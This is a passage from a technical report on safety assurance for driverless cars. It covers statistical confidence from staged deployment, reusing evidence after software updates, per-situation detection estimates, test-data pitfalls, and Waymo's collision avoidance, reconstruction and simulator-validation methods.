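The safety engineer Philip Koopman objected in a talk, *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), that this kind of argument exposes road users to undue risk, even when it starts from software that is "probably perfect". He made the same objection to phased rollouts of software updates, and proposed bootstrapping on the safety case instead of on vehicle tests. The schedule's numbers partly support his objection. In its last stage, nine cars cover 390,000 kilometres with a guarantee that allows a 10% chance of a fatal accident. At the American death rate that Kalra and Paddock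 used, human drivers would have about a 0.3% chance of a death over that distance. The true risk from the cars may be far below 10%, but the guarantee does not establish that. Staging is a sensible way to limit the damage from a mistake, but a company still needs other evidence that the first cars do not expose people nearby to unreasonable risk.

A growing fleet also reaches the limit of an assessor's confidence sooner than a fleet of fixed size. Bishop and colleagues call the amount of further operation that an assessor can accept the "confidence horizon". If five driverless trucks run in a mine for 24 months without a mishap, an assessor whose f allows five times as much operation again can accept another 600 truck-months, or ten years for five trucks. If a factory then starts adding ten trucks a month, the fleet will use up the 600 truck-months in about ten months. Adding three a month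 for the first year and ten a month after that keeps the horizon from falling below 15.4 months.

For a fleet that grows at a constant rate from nothing, if the assessor can accept x times as much further driving as the fleet has already done, the horizon in calendar time is √(x + 1) − 1 times the time elapsed. With x = 5, a year of clean operation supports about another year and a half, whatever the rate of production. A sudden increase in production shortens the horizon, but the horizon recovers if the clean record continues.

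In this model, a single accident destroys all confidence. Bishop and colleagues think that is reasonable early on, because a car that exactly meets a target of one serious accident per 100 million kilometres is very unlikely to have one in its first 100,000. It isn't reasonable later, because the same car has a 10% chance of an accident within about 10 million kilometres and a 50% chance within 70 million. The method therefore doesn't cover the period between the first accident-free months and the point when there have been enough accidents for ordinary statistics.

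It also assumes that the next period will resemble the last one, which tends to become less true as the fleet grows. One test car can't sample every district the later fleet will serve, summer driving is poor evidence about winter driving, and some failures appear only when many cars share the same streets.

### Reusing the record after a change

If the company replaces Q with R between stages, the calculation no longer applies as it stands. Bishop and colleagues point out that the calculation would still be useful if the company could show convincingly that the change had not reduced safety. The company could then count Q's miles as though R had driven them, and any error would be on the cautious side.

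Regulators already use assumptions of this sort. Transport rules refer to a system that is "globally at least equivalent" to the old one, and American medical-device rules to "substantial equivalence". *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) groups such claims with "proven in use", the argument that a system has already proved safe in service. But nobody can be certain that a change is harmless, and the rules don't specify how much weight to give an uncertain belief that it is.

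*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* quantifies that uncertainty. In its example, the car and city stay the same while the season changes from winter to summer. Because difficult scenarios make up 14% of driving in winter and 9% in summer, the assessor is 90% confident that the car fails no more often in summer. The assessor is also 80% confident, for each season separately, that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000, and wants to claim that it fails in at most one in 1,000 in summer. The paper reports a guaranteed confidence of 0.844 in that claim after 200 summer scenarios without a failure. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it only to about 0.899.

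Even that gain looks too large for the stated conditions. Without any winter driving, the problem reduces to the conservative Bayesian formula of the previous section, which gives 0.827. With winter driving, the conditions allow an assessor to hold these beliefs:

| Share of belief | Failure rate in winter | Failure rate in summer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | Fails every time | 1 in 10,000 |
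| 10% | Just above 1 in 1,000 | Just above 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | Never fails | Just above 1 in 1,000 |

Summer is no worse than winter in the first three rows, which add up to the required 90%. Updating these beliefs on 1,000 clean winter scenarios and 200 clean summer ones gives a confidence of 0.847. These beliefs meet the conditions, so the guaranteed confidence can't be higher than that. The winter record therefore adds at most two percentage points here, not the five or six reported. The paper omits its proof, so it's hard to tell where the difference arises.

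Clean winter driving can lower confidence in summer safety. Each clean winter scenario makes it more plausible that the car never fails in winter, and the only such car in the table, in the last row, is too dangerous in summer. After 10,000 clean winter scenarios, confidence in summer safety drops to 0.755, which is lower than with no winter driving.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) had already explained this effect in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*. In an example from earlier work, confidence in the new system rose until the old one had handled about 500 million demands without failure, then began to fall. They attributed the fall to the assumption itself. Being 90% confident that the new setting is no worse leaves a 10% probability that it is worse, and all of that 10% could belong to the case where the old setting was perfect.

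Their remedy is a stronger assumption, which they call "unconditional improvement". It holds that *whatever* the old failure rate really is, the new rate is no higher with probability g. Good news about the old system then never counts against the new one. As the old record grows without limit, the guaranteed confidence approaches

g(1 − e)^n / [g(1 − e)^n + (1 − g)(1 − b)^n]

where n is the number of clean trials since the change, e is the strict target and b is the bound the company wants to claim. This is the conservative formula from the previous section with g in place of a, the assessor's prior confidence in the target. However long the old record is, then, it can do no more than replace the assessor's confidence in the system with confidence in the *change*. With g = 0.9 and the 200 summer scenarios, the result is about 0.915. Before any summer driving it is 0.9, so a regulator who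 required only 90% could in theory accept the car for summer without a single new test.

The stronger assumption is reasonable for some changes. If engineers add an independent monitor that can stop the car and change nothing else, the new version should fail dangerously only in situations where the old one also did. The remaining doubt is about mistakes in the design or the analysis, and experience with similar changes may suggest how common those are. Only the weaker assumption is reasonable for a replacement written from scratch by a more careful team. Even if past replacements of this kind were usually better, the new system could easily be worse if the old one happened to be excellent.

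Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024), in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, combined this approach with prior confidence that the software is fault-free, which brings it close to what staged deployment needs. They found that evidence from before the change helps most when there is little operating experience after it, and that the benefit has limits.

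Frequent updates make it harder to carry confidence from one release to the next. If each of five updates has a 90% chance of doing no harm, and the chances are independent, the chance that none of them did harm is 59%. A company that relies on miles driven five releases ago needs much more than 90% confidence in each update, or a direct comparison between the newest release and the oldest.

### What could justify the assumption for a retrained network

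A retrained model can misclassify inputs that the old model classified correctly, even when average accuracy improves. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) calls such an input a "negative flip". These inputs can be well away from the borderline cases where one would look for them.

Suppose Q fails in 100 of 10,000 scenes recorded in one city, and R fails in 80. The recording includes 20 scenes with cyclists at dusk. Q handles all 20, and R fails in five. If the company moves to a city where cyclists at dusk make up 2% of scenes and nothing else differs, Q would fail in about 0.98% of scenes and R in about 1.24%. The assumption that R is no worse than Q, which was true in the first city, would then be false.

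One way to support the assumption is to run both releases on the same recorded scenes and count the flips. For a rare type of scene, it soon becomes hard to collect enough recordings. Under the classical bound, showing with 95% confidence that R fails in fewer than one in 1,000 of the dusk scenes that Q handled would take about 3,000 such scenes without a flip. Predicting flips would save much of that work, but *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), which studied language models, found no signal that predicted them reliably across updates.

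The company might point instead to a series of earlier updates that did no harm. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for repeated updates of learned driving planners, reports a series in which such a record would have been misleading. Six updates to a planner produced no detectable change in its overall driving score, which fell by 0.038, within the margin of error. The seventh, which trained it on scenes labelled "stationary", cut the score by 0.468. By Laplace's rule of succession, the (k + 1)/(k + 2) formula of the previous section, six harmless updates would have given the seventh a 7 in 8 chance of doing no harm. When the researchers applied the same update fourth in a different order, the score collapsed again, and the next update restored it. The same update did fairly little harm to a planner with another design. The harm evidently depended on the combination of update and planner,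 which a count of past successes leaves out.

Updating one part of a system can also make another part work less well. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026) examined the effect of replacing the network that interprets camera images while keeping the driving policy that uses its output. A policy trained on the old network's output may not work properly with the new network's output, even if the new network is more accurate. In the hardest case, where the new network was trained on a different kind of data, retraining or fine-tuning the rest of the system brought only marginal gains.

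Limiting what an update can change is more promising. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) describes a method that changes the original policy mainly where it was unsafe. The researchers counted separately how many unsafe scenarios each method repaired and how many safe ones stayed safe, which is the right way to look for hidden harm. Retraining the whole network for safety repaired 45.5% of the unsafe scenarios, fewer than the selective method. This kind of edit is closer to the added monitor than ordinary retraining is. However, it still relies on estimates of which situations are safe, and if those estimates are wrong in a rare case, the safety argument is wrong too.

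For ordinary retraining, then, a high value of g is hard to justify from evidence about the network alone. An unchanged safety subsystem that catches most of the network's errors would help, as would direct comparisons in the situations that cause the worst injuries. Without either, it is better to use the old record as an initial estimate of the crash rate and correct it with new experience.

### Moving weight from prediction to experience

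Insurers have long done roughly this when they weigh a new customer's short claims record against a prediction based on similar customers. Their credibility formula sets the weight of the customer's record at

Z = n / (n + k)

where n is the amount of the customer's own experience and k is a constant in the same units. The estimate is then Z times the observed rate plus (1 − Z) times the predicted rate. When n equals k, prediction and experience count equally, so k is in effect the amount of experience that the prediction is worth. Actuaries make k large when individual results fluctuate a lot by chance, and small when customers really do differ from one another.

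Suppose the company uses Q's record and its simulations to predict two injury crashes per million miles for R in city C, and sets k at 5 million miles. R then has four crashes per million miles.

| R's own miles | Weight on experience (Z) | Estimated crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 million | 0.17 | 2.3 |
| 5 million | 0.50 | 3.0 |
| 45 million | 0.90 | 3.8 |

With the formula, a company doesn't have to choose between keeping the old record and discarding it. But the formula is less cautious than the conservative methods because it gives a best estimate rather than a guaranteed bound, and a company that sets k too high can dismiss bad results for a long time. A reviewer should ask how the company chose k and whether it did so before it had the crash data.

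Frequent releases limit how much weight the estimate can give to observed driving. The hypothetical fleet of 100 cars in the previous section drives about 3.7 million miles in two months. If the company releases a new version every two months and restarts its count each time, Z never rises above 0.43, so the estimate always depends mainly on prediction.

### Keeping separate accounts for separate situations

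A single failure rate for a whole city can hide a higher rate in particular situations, such as encounters with cyclists at dusk. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) propose dividing the operating domain into situations, such as rain at night or fog at dawn, and updating confidence separately for each. The method covers one learned component at a time, such as the network that detects pedestrians. That component can run in "shadow mode", where engineers record its output but the car doesn't act on it.

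Within each situation, the method uses the credibility formula with a very small k. For a question with two answers, such as whether the network detected or missed a person, k is usually 2. The prior then counts as much as two observations, and the remaining uncertainty is 2/(n + 2). If the situation is uncertain, the method splits the observation between the possible situations. A miss that had an 80% probability of happening in fog and a 20% probability of happening in clear weather adds 0.8 of a miss to the fog record and 0.2 to the clear-weather record.

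Herd and colleagues tested the method on a network that detects objects in photographs of American traffic. These are the results for people, with a starting assumption of 50%:

| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
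| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The pooled figure of 65.3% looks precise and is nearly right for a clear day, but the network missed most of the people in fog at dawn or dusk. When Herd and colleagues combined the separate estimates for each situation into one overall rate, they got the same 65.3% but with about 21 times as much uncertainty, because this method accounts for how little evidence there is for some situations.

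Separate accounts are also useful when a company moves to another city, because the company can weight each account by how often that situation occurs there. If 1% of situations in a city were fog at dawn or dusk and the rest were clear days, the expected detection rate would be about 64.6%. With 20% fog, it would be 57%. This assumes that fog is equally difficult in both cities, which is much narrower and easier to test than the assumption that the new city is no worse overall.

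The account for fog rests on 22 people, some of whom may have been in the same photograph. Even if every sighting was independent, the result would be compatible with detection rates between roughly 10% and 44%, so the uncertainty of 0.083 can be falsely reassuring. Labelling errors also affect the fog account most. When Herd and colleagues deliberately moved clear-day results into it, the estimate for fog rose noticeably after only a small transfer, while an account with more data changed less. Missing a person in one photograph also does not necessarily lead to a crash, since the car may detect the same person a moment later.

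Dividing the accounts more finely makes them more informative but leaves less evidence in each. Three conditions with two values each produce eight situations, and ten produce 1,024. In the test data, a truck on a foggy night appeared once, and the network missed it. CUBICS estimates the detection rate for that situation at 33%, which mostly reflects the starting assumption, with an uncertainty of 0.67. Ordinary driving would reduce that uncertainty slowly, so Herd and colleagues recommend targeted tests for such situations.

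## What simulation and scenario tests can show before deployment

Fog at dawn is rare, so a company that relies on road driving may have to decide whether to deploy release R with very little evidence of how it handles fog. In a test, the company can choose the situation. It can run the pedestrian detector on foggy photographs that were not in its training data, or push a dummy into the car's path on a test track. It can rebuild a fatal crash in a simulator with R in place of one of the drivers. It can also replay a moment when a safety driver took over and calculate what would have happened otherwise.

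The company can do all this before R carries a passenger and repeat much of it for the next release. The drawback is that somebody chose the situations, and they are all artificial to some degree.

### Test data for a learned component

Engineers train a model on one set of examples and measure its errors on another, the held-out test set. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) gives three conditions for trusting the result. The developers must not have used the test data while building the model, the data must represent the conditions of use, and the labels must be correct.

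Suppose a stop-sign detector misses 0.1% of signs by day and 1% at night, and a fifth of the signs it meets in service are at night. It will miss 0.28% overall. If only 2% of the test images were taken at night, the measured miss rate will be about 0.12%, less than half the real one. Collecting more images in the same proportions won't correct this error, though it will make the estimate look more precise.

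Test images can also leak into training without anyone copying a file. A camera takes many pictures of the same junction within a second or two. If engineers shuffle the pictures before dividing them, near-duplicates end up in both the training and test sets, and the network can score well on the test by memorizing the junction. Dividing the data by drive or by district prevents the most obvious leaks.

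Reusing one test set does similar damage more slowly. If the company tries 20 candidate networks, each just bad enough to have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%, assuming their results are independent. The company has then used the test images to choose a network, even though nobody trained on them. Engineers who study the failures and fix them are also fitting the network to those images. A second test set, used only once, on the final candidate, avoids both problems.

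Label errors matter most when the network is accurate, because they may then be as common as the network's mistakes. Jöckel and colleagues show how software can flag doubtful labels for people to check, and how to record the data and model versions so that an outside assessor can repeat the work. Some wrong labels will remain, and the safety argument has to allow for them.

### From an error rate to a bounded claim

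*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) works through the arithmetic for a stop-sign detector on German roads. The dangerous failure is missing a sign without signalling to the rest of the car that the output may be wrong. The target is 99.99% confidence that this happens for fewer than 0.2% of images with a stop sign.

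The test set has 100,000 such images. A detector exactly at the limit would miss 200 of them on average, and would miss fewer than 149 by luck in only about one of every 10,000 tests. To pass the test, the detector therefore has to miss fewer than 149.

This assumes that the car never leaves the conditions of the test. But it may cross into France, or Germany may redesign the sign. Nobody can test everything outside the intended conditions, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the detector always fails there. If 0.05% of its use is outside those conditions, the resulting failures make up a quarter of the number permitted.

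Evidence from operation can recover some of this loss. A monitor that flags doubtful answers gives the car a chance to slow down. In the example, the monitor catches 85 of about 200 failures, which supports a claim, at the required confidence, that it catches about 30% of failures. A GPS check catches 99% of uses outside Germany, which make up half of all use outside the intended conditions.

| What the argument includes | Highest miss rate the test may leave possible | The same, if 0.1% of labels are wrong |
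|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Also use outside the intended conditions | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Also the monitor | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Also the GPS check | 0.25% | 0.15% |

The last column gives the worst case, in which every wrong label hides a missed sign. In the first row, the permitted number of misses then falls from under 149 to under 64. In this example, the wrong labels lower the permitted number by more than the monitor raises it, so correcting them would be more worthwhile than it might seem.

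The 0.05% figure is the least certain number in the calculation. Kläs and colleagues note that a company can rarely derive it from statistics alone and will need pessimistic estimates from experts. They also recommend more advanced programs that detect unfamiliar images, but they would not count any benefit from these programs in the calculation. Measuring how well such a program works would require a representative sample of everything outside the intended conditions, and no such sample exists.

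The result is still a claim about images. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) criticises an earlier safety-case template for including sample claims about crashes per million miles and about the share of traffic lights a detector recognises, but no argument connecting the two. Its method starts from a dangerous situation, such as a left turn in front of an oncoming car. Analysts work out which sequences of missed detections would make the turning car go too early, then put bounds on how often the situation arises, how often such a sequence occurs in it, and how often a crash follows.

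Tests need to measure how often a detector misses an object several times in a row, as well as how often it misses one in a single image. Consecutive images show the same car in the same light, so a detector that misses the car once is likely to miss it again. If a detector misses an oncoming car in 1% of images, treating the misses as independent gives a one in ten billion chance of five in a row, which could be too low by many orders of magnitude.

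### Waymo's collision avoidance tests

A test of the whole car avoids some of this reasoning, because the car either collides or doesn't. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the tests that Waymo ran before it started driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. They are part of a set of twelve acceptance criteria. In every scenario, another road user does something surprising, such as running a red light, and Waymo's software has to brake or swerve.

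To find scenarios, engineers listed combinations of road users, manoeuvres and road layouts that could produce a conflict, then checked the list against databases of crashes by human drivers. Police reports contain little about the seconds before impact, so the engineers also used video and sensor recordings of crashes and near-crashes. They took more scenarios from Waymo's own driving.

Waymo started with its scenarios for Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, and looked for ways the new cities differed. Its cars met eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the new areas. Crowds of more than 20 people within ten seconds were 50 times as likely in San Francisco as in Chandler, and people on scooters or skateboards passed close and fast 17 times as often. Waymo added scenarios in which a pedestrian breaks out of a crowd, a scooter rider suddenly leaves a crosswalk, and someone jumps from the back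 of a double-parked truck.

Test drivers acted out most of the scenarios on a closed track, with dummies where people would have been in danger. Waymo recorded the sensor data and fed it to each new release in a simulator, sometimes moving the other road users to make the conflict more urgent. If a scenario was too dangerous or impractical to stage, Waymo simulated the sensor data as well. The final set had over 13,000 scenarios, 48% with pedestrians or cyclists and 52% with vehicles.

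### The attentive driver as a benchmark

No driver could avoid a collision in some of these conflicts, so a count of collisions alone would be weak evidence of how well the software drives. Waymo compares its software with a model of a sober human driver who is always looking at the danger. The model is idealized, because every real driver looks away at times.

The model's response time comes from recordings of human drivers whose eyes were on the road, and depends on how quickly the danger becomes obvious. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which the simulated driver reaches full braking, 8.3 metres per second squared, in about 0.3 seconds. At 30 miles per hour, it needs about 13 metres to stop once it starts to brake, and every half-second of delay before braking adds nearly seven metres. Waymo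 runs the model with braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best outcome, which gives the model an advantage over a person, who has to pick one.

Kusano and colleagues divided the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict. In each group, Waymo's software had to do at least as well as the model at avoiding both collisions and events with a substantial risk of serious injury. It also had to do so across all vehicle scenarios combined and across all pedestrian and cyclist scenarios combined. The combined pedestrian and cyclist comparison used a faster simulated driver.

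The software passed on both counts. The published result doesn't include the number of collisions for the software or for the model in any group, and *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes the specific scenarios and metrics as proprietary, so readers can't tell whether the software passed narrowly or comfortably. This matters because the simulator's results vary between runs. When Waymo repeated the evaluation about ten times with the same software, the collision score in a group could change by about 1.5% of its scenarios, which is five or six collisions in a group of average size.

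The design does deal well with whether an unsafe release would have failed. Before testing the software, Waymo ran slower and faster versions of the simulated driver and checked whether their collision rates differed significantly in each group of scenarios. Where they didn't, it added scenarios. A release that reacts too slowly should therefore show up in the results.

Coverage is harder to establish. Waymo reviewed 419 events in which a test driver took over during a conflict that another road user had started, and the simulator predicted a collision without the takeover. The scenario library didn't cover 106 of them (25%), including 46 in which vehicles left parking spots or driveways in novel ways. Waymo added the missing scenarios, but it would need a new set of events to find out how much the library still missed.

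The tests also leave out conflicts that Waymo's own car starts, for instance by pulling out in front of someone. They leave out sensor failures, and they don't count collisions in which a third vehicle hits the car after a hard stop. Waymo uses other methods for failures of this kind and to find unknown ones.

The scenarios also aren't weighted by how often they occur, so nobody can convert the score into a crash rate. Suppose human drivers meet ten urgent conflicts per million miles and crash in 20% of them, while R crashes in only 10%. If R's hesitant driving gets it into 30 conflicts per million miles, it will crash three times in that distance while humans crash twice, even though R is less likely to crash in each conflict.

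The benchmark can't detect this, because the simulated driver takes over from the car's own speed and position when the conflict begins. Kusano and colleagues report a release that braked earlier and harder for pedestrians than the previous one, which had passed close by them. The new release had more simulated collisions in one group of scenarios, but its earlier braking also changed when the simulated driver began to react, and relative to that driver the difference was a single collision. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and made no further changes. That judgement may well have been right, but someone had to look at the individual scenarios to make it.

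Regulators use attentive-driver models too. UN Regulation 157, an older rule for automated lane keeping, contains two models of a "competent and careful" driver, which Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) examine in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*. Scanlon and colleagues object to the fixed response times in such rules because people respond faster when a danger becomes obvious quickly. A benchmark that reacts too slowly can let a poor system pass. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) found another gap in Regulation 157, which takes human driving as its baseline without tying that baseline to the system's own operating domain.

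Under a proposed UN rule, an automated system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) uses traffic data to estimate which situations are reasonably foreseeable, and simulations of a skilled driver to estimate how often a collision is unavoidable. The second estimate again depends on whether the simulated driver behaves like a real one.

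### Reconstructed fatal crashes

Scanlon and colleagues applied Waymo's benchmark to real fatal crashes, starting with all 107 that occurred in Chandler from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them from police reports, photographs and other records. The firm did not know who would use the work or why, which helps protect against reconstructions that favor the software.

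After Scanlon and colleagues excluded crashes involving vehicles or roads that the software wasn't meant for, 72 crashes remained. The software could replace either party in some of them, which gave 91 simulations. It avoided a crash in all 52 simulations where it replaced the person who had started the conflict, and in 32 of the 39 (82%) where it replaced the person who had to respond.

Of the seven remaining collisions, three were hits from behind that the car in front could do nothing about, and four happened at intersections. In 20 of the 39 responding cases, the software avoided the crash by ordinary careful driving, such as slowing early. The other 16 required urgent braking or steering, and here Scanlon and colleagues compared it with the simulated attentive driver:

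| In the 16 urgent conflicts | Waymo's software | Simulated attentive driver |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

The difference in collisions comes from two cases. If the two drivers were equally good, both cases would favour Waymo's software one time in four. The injury figures are more informative, because the software had the lower predicted risk in all six conflicts where either driver crashed, mainly because it reacted earlier. In three of those six, the simulated human hadn't begun to brake or swerve before impact.

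The perfect score in the other 52 simulations doesn't reveal much about mistakes that only the software would make. Many drivers in these crashes were impaired, and the simulated software could keep to the speed limit and stop at red lights. Replacing a driver who ran a red light with software that stops for one removes the crash almost automatically.

Any collection of human crashes has a related bias because it leaves out the conflicts that people handled well. Suppose that out of 1,000 conflicts of some kind, human drivers crash in one and R crashes in ten, and that R is no more or less likely to crash in the conflicts where humans do. R would avoid about 99% of the reconstructed human crashes but crash ten times as often as humans overall. Reconstructions are good evidence that the software can handle situations that have killed people, but to estimate its crash rate, the company needs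 to know how the software performs in ordinary driving.

### Replaying what a safety driver prevented

Test driving with a safety driver samples ordinary situations, but the safety driver prevents some of the collisions the company wants to count. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo estimates these prevented collisions. For each takeover, Waymo simulates what the software would have done next, using the car's position, speed and recorded sensor data.

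If the simulated car overlaps with the recorded position of another road user, the two might have collided. But the other road user might have reacted differently to the simulated car's movement. Suppose the software starts to slow for a pedestrian, and the safety driver takes over and speeds up again. The car behind has no reason to brake, so when its recorded movement is replayed, it drives into the slower simulated car. Waymo therefore replaces the recorded movement with a model of how that driver would have responded. In these simulations, more than 99.9% of takeovers had not prevented any contact.

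Schwall and colleagues used the software version running at each takeover. The newest version would probably have done better, but partly because engineers had learned from those events, which would have been another case of test data leaking into development.

In 6.1 million miles around Phoenix in 2019, with safety drivers, there were 17 real contacts and 29 simulated ones. They include very minor events, such as a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car. Waymo's cars also drove 65,000 miles there without anyone at the wheel, from January 2019 to September 2020, and had one collision. These figures allow a rough check of the prediction:

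| | Contacts | Miles | Contacts per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted from driving with safety drivers | 46 | 6.1 million | 7.5 |
| Observed without a driver | 1 | 65,000 | 15 |

At the predicted rate, the driverless cars would have had about 0.5 contacts on average, with about a 39% chance of at least one. One collision is therefore consistent with the prediction, but it's very weak evidence that the prediction was right. With one event in 65,000 miles, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.4 to 86 per million miles, so the true rate could be more than ten times the predicted one.

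The comparison has other problems. Waymo chose the end date to include its only driverless collision, which raises the observed rate. Part of the driverless record comes from the pandemic, when traffic was unusual, while the prediction comes entirely from 2019. For a fair test, a company should write down its prediction for a particular release before launch, along with what counts as a contact and when the count will end.

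The company would also need more miles. It would need about 1.2 million driverless miles to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that the true rate was twice the predicted one. Even that would test only the prediction for contacts in general. None of the 46 contacts was likely to cause a severe injury, so these data can't check a prediction about severe injuries.

### Whether to believe the simulator

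Nearly two-thirds of the predicted contacts in that example happened only in a simulator. Before relying on them, an assessor needs to know how much the simulator differs from reality and whether that difference could change the verdict.

The most direct check on a simulator is to run the same scenario physically. Before each new driverless service, Waymo repeats about 70 of its collision avoidance scenarios on a track with the same candidate software. Kusano and colleagues require the simulator to produce at least as many collisions as the track. They also require the simulated car to be level with or ahead of the real one at the same moment in most scenarios, which means that it doesn't brake better than the real car. They report that the simulator is conservative in this sense.

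Both criteria leave room for error. The first compares totals, so a simulator could miss five real collisions, predict five that never happened and still pass. The comparison also relies on soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists that a car can safely hit, so it does not directly check simulated collisions with other vehicles, which are the subject of about half the scenarios. An assessor should ask for the results of each scenario and for evidence that agreement on dummies extends to other vehicles.

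Sensitivity analysis changes an uncertain input and measures how much the result changes. At 30 miles per hour, reducing the maximum braking from 8.3 to 6 metres per second squared adds about four metres to the stopping distance. The company needs to measure tyre grip carefully if this turns many near misses into collisions, but a rough value is enough if it changes hardly any. Waymo repeated its whole set of scenarios in simulated light fog, because the cars would have to drive in it. It also sets the simulated processing time for each part of the software to a value exceeded only 5% of the time on the road, so the simulated car usually reacts a little later than a real one would. This cautious setting is sensible, but it doesn't show how strongly the result depends on processing time.

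Some uncertainty will remain, and the company should include it in the result. For simplicity, Schwall and colleagues gave each simulated person a single fixed response, but noted that a range of responses could be used instead. If another driver would brake in time 70% of the time, a fixed model may record no collision, and so miss about three collisions in ten such events.

The company has to control versions of the simulator as well as the driving software. If it improves the simulator between releases Q and R, R may score better because of that change. Running Q again in the new simulator separates the two effects. The records should show which versions of the software, map, scenario set and simulator produced each result, since otherwise nobody can repeat it.

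The new UN global technical regulation calls for a combination of virtual, track and real-world testing, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry in a database of vehicle rules. The parallel rule for parties to the 1958 agreement will be UN Regulation 185. A draft guidance document from May 2026 explains how to apply both and, according to GlobalAutoRegs, adds no obligations. Kusano and colleagues cite UN validation guidelines that call for a simulator as accurate as its purpose requires.

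The European Commission's 2022 regulation, which sets out five properties of a credible simulation, remains in force. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that an amendment to it took effect on 24 March 2026. The amendment adds provisions for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself, and removes the limit on how many vehicles with such systems a manufacturer can get approved. In a larger fleet, any error that the simulator missed will affect more cars.

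Other people are probably the hardest thing to simulate. Drivers adapt to traffic, to the risk they perceive and to one another. Connected Automated Driving's *Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* (2026) describes an EU project, BERTHA, that built new driver models to represent this variety. Such models need checking against real behaviour in the situations where the safety case uses them, because a model that accurately reproduces how drivers follow traffic on a motorway may still mispredict what they do half a second before a crash.

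Kusano and colleagues report that Waymo was creating a growing share of its new scenarios with simulated sensor data, and that test results depend heavily on how realistic those data are. A simulator that learns from recorded driving has the same trouble with rare events as a learned driver, because the recordings contain few of them. If the company trains both on the same recordings, the simulator may draw cyclists in fog too clearly, and the driving software may then detect them in the simulator but miss them on the road. More simulated miles would not expose the error. The company would have to record real cyclists in fog, keep those recordings out of the training of both systems, and compare them with the simulation.

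## How a developer builds evidence into each release

To make that comparison, the company has to set the foggy recordings aside well before release R exists. The people who approve R also have to see the result and be free to act on it. Records of these arrangements are process evidence, and a company that keeps changing its software has to produce much of this evidence again for each release.

Waymo has published the most detailed account of how a driverless-car company builds safety evidence into each release. Waymo's own staff wrote it, and they describe their methods without giving results for any particular release, so readers learn much more about what Waymo sets out to do than about how well the company does it.

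### From development to approval to service

In 2023, Favarò and colleagues described three stages in Waymo's work on safety. In the first, development, the company starts by choosing the vehicle, the operating domain, the size of the deployment and how it will operate the fleet. Engineers then look for hazards in the design of the car (a blind spot between sensors), in its driving (passing too close to people) and in the service around it (an intruder getting into the car). They turn these hazards into requirements and test the car against those requirements over many cycles.

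The second stage is the readiness review, where the company decides whether a fixed combination of hardware and software is ready for a particular deployment. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, a review precedes every major change, such as a safety-relevant software update, a new area or a new vehicle. The reviewers receive R's test results from the development teams and road data from earlier releases that behave enough like R for the data to remain relevant. They use this evidence to predict how R will perform without a driver. They also assess whether staff are ready to monitor the fleet and respond to emergencies.

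In the third stage, R carries passengers and confidence in it grows with experience. The reviewers have given staff a prediction and limits on where and how much R may drive. Staff watch for departures from the prediction and use what they learn to develop the next release.

Suppose engineers find that R's pedestrian detector often misses people in fog at dawn. They write a requirement for this case, and R fails it, so the reviewers approve R for clear mornings only. In service, fog keeps arriving on mornings when the forecast was clear. The engineers then require the next release to recognise fog early and pull over.

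No list of requirements is complete, so R may pass every test at the review and still have a hazard that the company discovers only on the road. The third stage therefore also checks how thorough the first was.

### Assessing the safety case itself

Waymo calls its method for checking a safety case the Case Credibility Assessment. Favarò and colleagues divide it into the credibility of the argument, the evidence and the implementation.

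For the argument, assessors first ask whether each acceptance criterion is reasonable: whether it measures something that matters, and whether the company can justify the target. They then ask whether the criteria are suitable as a set, which requires sound logic and enough combined support for the main claim. To find gaps in the criteria for driving behaviour, Waymo classifies each one in five ways:

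- how severe the possible harm is
- whether the car starts the conflict or responds to someone else
- whether the car has to obey a rule, stay out of a conflict or avoid a collision once a conflict has begun
- whether the car is working normally or has a fault
- whether the criterion applies to single events or to averages

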